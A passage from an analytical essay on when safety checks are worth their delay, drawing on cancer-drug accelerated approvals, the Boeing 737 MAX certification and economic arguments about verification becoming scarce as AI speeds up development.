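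The study couldn't measure software quality directly, so it doesn't show whether developers checked their code as carefully as before. A team building a flight computer can't skip a review when it is in a hurry, as many software teams can, so verification probably limits its speed more, but nobody seems to have measured how much more.

### When is a check worth the delay?

A check is worth doing if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents:

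cost of the check < (chance of failure without it − chance with it) × loss from a failure

Suppose a check costs £50 million in delay and cuts the chance of a failure from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. It saves an average of 0.9 per cent of the cost of a failure, so it is worth doing if a failure would cost more than about £5.6 billion. The average saving would be £90 million for a £10 billion failure but only £18 million for a £2 billion one.

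Checks become harder to justify as the product gets safer. If a second £50 million check cut the chance of a £10 billion loss from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, it would reduce the expected loss by only £9 million, although it would remove the same share of the remaining risk as the first.

This works well enough for ordinary commercial losses, but in safety-critical work the probabilities are often guesses. To support a failure rate of 0.1 per cent from experience alone, the company would need about 3,000 similar products without a failure. If the check cuts the chance only to 0.6 per cent, it saves an expected £40 million on the £10 billion loss, which is less than the check costs. The company can still work out how much risk the check must remove to pay for itself, which is half a percentage point. Engineers may be able to judge whether a reduction of that size is plausible without knowing the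 exact figures.

Averages are also a poor guide to irreversible harm. A company with a hundred projects can offset a loss on one with savings on the other 99, but people who die in an accident gain nothing from those savings. Delay also keeps more options open, because a company can usually release a product a year later but can't undo an accident. If better evidence is likely to arrive soon, the company has a reason to wait that the £50 million and £90 million figures don't include.

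The rule goes most badly wrong when other people bear the losses. Suppose the company is worth £3 billion. It can't lose more than that, however much damage it does, so the check saves its owners only 0.9 per cent of £3 billion, or £27 million. They would skip a check that is worth £90 million to everyone affected. If the law made the company insure the full £10 billion, the check would cut a fair premium by £90 million, and the owners would want to do it.

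### Cancer drugs approved on early evidence

Drug regulators have long accepted weaker evidence in exchange for speed. Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious condition if it improves a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size on a scan, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the FDA is satisfied with the result, it converts the approval to a regular one.

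Three studies examined how accelerated approval worked for cancer drugs. The broadest, *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, covers all such approvals from 1992 to 2022. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) covers 90 approvals from 2012 to 2020. A study by Liu and colleagues, reported by AACR (2024), covers 46 from 2013 to 2017. Each approval is for one use of a drug, so the same drug can count several times.

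| Approvals granted in | Total | Converted to regular approval | Withdrawn | Still awaiting confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2022 | 167 | 102 | 31 | 34 |
| 2012–2020 | 90 | 51 | 16 | 23 |
| 2013–2017 | 46 | 29 | 10 | 7 |

About six in ten approvals became regular ones, but fewer of the drugs were shown to help patients live longer or better. In Liu and colleagues' study, 43 per cent had shown such a benefit in confirmatory trials. Of the 29 that the FDA converted, 14 had improved survival, according to RAPS (2024). Naci and colleagues found evidence of longer survival for 27 of their 90 approvals and evidence against it for 30, while the effect of the other 33 on survival was unknown.

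Naci and colleagues estimate that early access still gave about 179,000 patients on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, a total of 76,164 extra life-years. Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, accounted for 68 per cent of that total. The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per life-year, compared with a usual US limit of $100,000 to $150,000. The estimate assumes that drugs without survival data gave patients no benefit, which may be too pessimistic for some of them.

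Accelerated approval is meant to be reversible, but the median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years, and about 17 per cent of the Medicare patients took a drug for a use that later lost its approval. In breast cancer, uses with a survival benefit moved to regular approval after an average of 16 months, while those without one spent an average of 36 months under accelerated approval. As a result, most patients who got early access took a drug that didn't extend their lives.

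### Delegated checks on the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA saved effort on the 737 MAX by letting the manufacturer do some of the checking. According to Good Morning America, the agency delegates part of the approval work to companies such as Boeing under a programme that Congress mandated. Critics say this creates a conflict of interest, because the people doing the checks work for a company that wants to sell the aircraft.

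The fullest account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff. It blames the two crashes, which killed 346 people, on faulty technical assumptions, pressure to keep production moving, Boeing's lack of openness and weak FAA oversight. In several cases, delegation to Boeing employees left the FAA without important safety information, according to ASIS International. FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

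Boeing and the FAA suggested that the approval had followed the rules, which the committee's staff took as evidence that the rules were inadequate. But nobody can rerun the approval without delegation, and FAA engineers might also have missed the danger of relying on a single sensor. The case is stronger evidence that a check loses value when the people doing it have a reason to want a pass. *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) reports that Boeing lost billions of dollars, so in hindsight even a long delay would probably have cost the company less.

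A warning also failed to reach the people who needed it. The day before the first crash, MCAS pushed down the nose of the same aircraft. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the power to the tail control that MCAS was moving. The captain recorded the warning messages in the maintenance log but not the remedy. The next crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. Airlines kept flying the model, and the second crash came less than five months later.

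### What does delay cost?

Waiting for evidence can also cause deaths. *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies* examined 27 trials in which a cancer drug extended survival, and multiplied each survival gain by the number of people who die of that cancer each year. It estimated that approving a drug one year sooner would have saved a median of 79,920 life-years worldwide. This estimate is high because it includes only drugs that worked and in effect assumes that everyone dying of the cancer would have received the drug.

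Other studies compare countries. *Clinical and economic impact of the availability of innovative therapies* estimates that men in five Latin American countries lost 114,477 years of life because regulators approved new lung cancer drugs late. *Unequal Access to Newly Registered Cancer Drugs Leads to Potential Loss* (Uyl-de Groot, Heine and colleagues, 2020) found that European approval of 12 cancer drugs came an average of 242 days after US approval. Patients' access then varied widely between countries, so checking the evidence was only part of the delay. The research is thin; *Impact of Systemic Delays for Patient Access to Oncology Drugs* started with 972 articles and ended up with four on delays caused by the health system.

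Some people conclude that regulators demand too much proof. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an essay arguing that slow ethics approval leads to deaths, cites the economist Sam Peltzman, who found in 1973 that a US law requiring proof that drugs work had slowed new drugs without measurably improving safety. The essay also cites an analysis of pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly. The analysis concludes that regulators should accept a 24 to 28 per cent chance of a useless drug passing its trial, instead of the usual 2.5 per cent. At 25 per cent, about 50 of 200 useless drugs would pass, instead of five. This would be a bigger problem if AI led to many more weak candidates entering trials.

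Early approval is also easier to justify when a regulator can reverse a mistake quickly. Suppose a drug saves 10,000 life-years a year if it works, and causes side effects that take away 2,000 a year if it doesn't. A confirmatory trial takes one year. Approving the drug before the trial gains 10,000 life-years if it works, or loses 2,000 if it doesn't and is withdrawn when the trial ends. Early approval therefore helps on average if the drug has more than about a 17 per cent chance of working. If a useless drug stays on sale for four years instead of one, the loss is 8,000 and the chance has to be above 44 per cent.

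The harm from delay also depends on what people have in the meantime. A patient with pancreatic cancer may have no good alternative. Passengers waiting for a new flight computer can fly on existing aircraft, which are already very safe, so that delay mostly costs money.

### What should change as AI gets faster?

One answer is to reduce the time and effort that verification takes, as ARIA's programme aims to do. The proof of the xv6 kernel suggests this approach can work very well when people can write down exactly what to prove, but it doesn't shorten a year-long drug trial.

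Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, are less optimistic about cost. In their model, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep making work cheaper to automate, but human time and the wait for results limit how cheap it can be to verify. Verification therefore becomes the scarce input that limits useful output. The most dangerous work in the model is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Companies gain by releasing it anyway, while others bear much of the risk, as in the example of the £3 billion company.

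Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good reviewers to shrink. Engineers learn to judge work partly by doing routine tasks early in their careers, and AI is taking over those tasks. Experienced staff are also turning what they know into training data for their replacements. Catalini and colleagues want companies to be liable for the harm they cause, and governments to treat verification tools and trustworthy data as public goods.

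This conclusion is theoretical rather than measured. Its pessimism about how much effort checking takes seems right for work that only people can judge, such as a hazard analysis. It fits less well where a small program can check a million-line proof in an hour or two. Also, a company that needs a regulator's approval can't simply release an unverified product, although the 737 MAX shows that approval may protect less than it appears to.

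Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical areas. According to Prospect, they expect it to take decades to transform most fields. They point out that AI tools for predicting conditions such as sepsis often fail in hospitals, and that the many unusual situations on the road have held back self-driving cars. *AI is Not Normal Technology* criticises them for understating AI's impact but accepts that adoption is slow in these areas.

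AI that only helps to develop a product can spread faster than AI that makes decisions once deployed, because a company can start using a drafting tool without waiting for a regulator to approve it. A drug manufacturer that received an FDA warning letter was already using AI to write its specifications and production records. So development work may change quickly even where finished products are adopted slowly.

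Guerra and Khlaaf's argument about nuclear licensing implies that safety thresholds should stay the same, however fast AI produces the documents. Verification can still get faster if "threshold" means the level of safety rather than the length of a review. A regulator can accept a proof that took three months instead of ten years without accepting a higher risk of an accident. The main disagreement is with people who think the present level of proof is already too strict. The evidence on delay gives them a reasonable case for fatal diseases with few treatments, but it doesn't apply to aircraft or reactors.

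### Saving time without accepting more risk

The most direct way to save time is to concentrate effort where a failure would do the most harm, as DO-178C does with its levels. Suppose a product has 100 parts, and each costs £1 million to check thoroughly or £100,000 to check lightly. Checking every part thoroughly would cost £100 million. If only ten parts could cause a death, checking those ten thoroughly and the rest lightly would cost £19 million. The £81 million saving depends on rating the parts correctly, so it is worth spending some of it on an independent review of the ratings.

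A company can also release a product in stages, which can expose common faults while few people are at risk. If 20 aircraft with a new flight computer each fly eight hours a day for 100 days, they log 16,000 hours. Even with no failures, that only supports a claim of less than about one failure per 5,000 hours, so staged release can't replace the evidence a flight computer needs before it carries passengers.

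Staged release works only if people notice the warnings and can withdraw the product quickly. The company should decide in advance what would make it stop, because that decision will be harder once customers depend on the product. Software is often the easiest to reverse, as when Airbus removed the risk to its A320s by going back to the previous version. Some cancer drugs have taken years to withdraw, and nobody can reverse a release of radioactive material.

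Reusing verified parts saves time without exposing anyone to an unproven design. If ten products use a kernel that took 20 person-years to prove correct, the effort averages 2 person-years per product. Each product's team still has to confirm that the proof's assumptions hold for that product, for example that the new processor behaves like the old one.

That check matters most when a product seems familiar. The 737 MAX was the 12th variant of an aircraft the FAA first approved in 1967. Its new, larger engines made it less stable in some situations, and Boeing added MCAS to compensate. Fifty years of experience with earlier 737s provided good evidence about the unchanged parts but none about MCAS.
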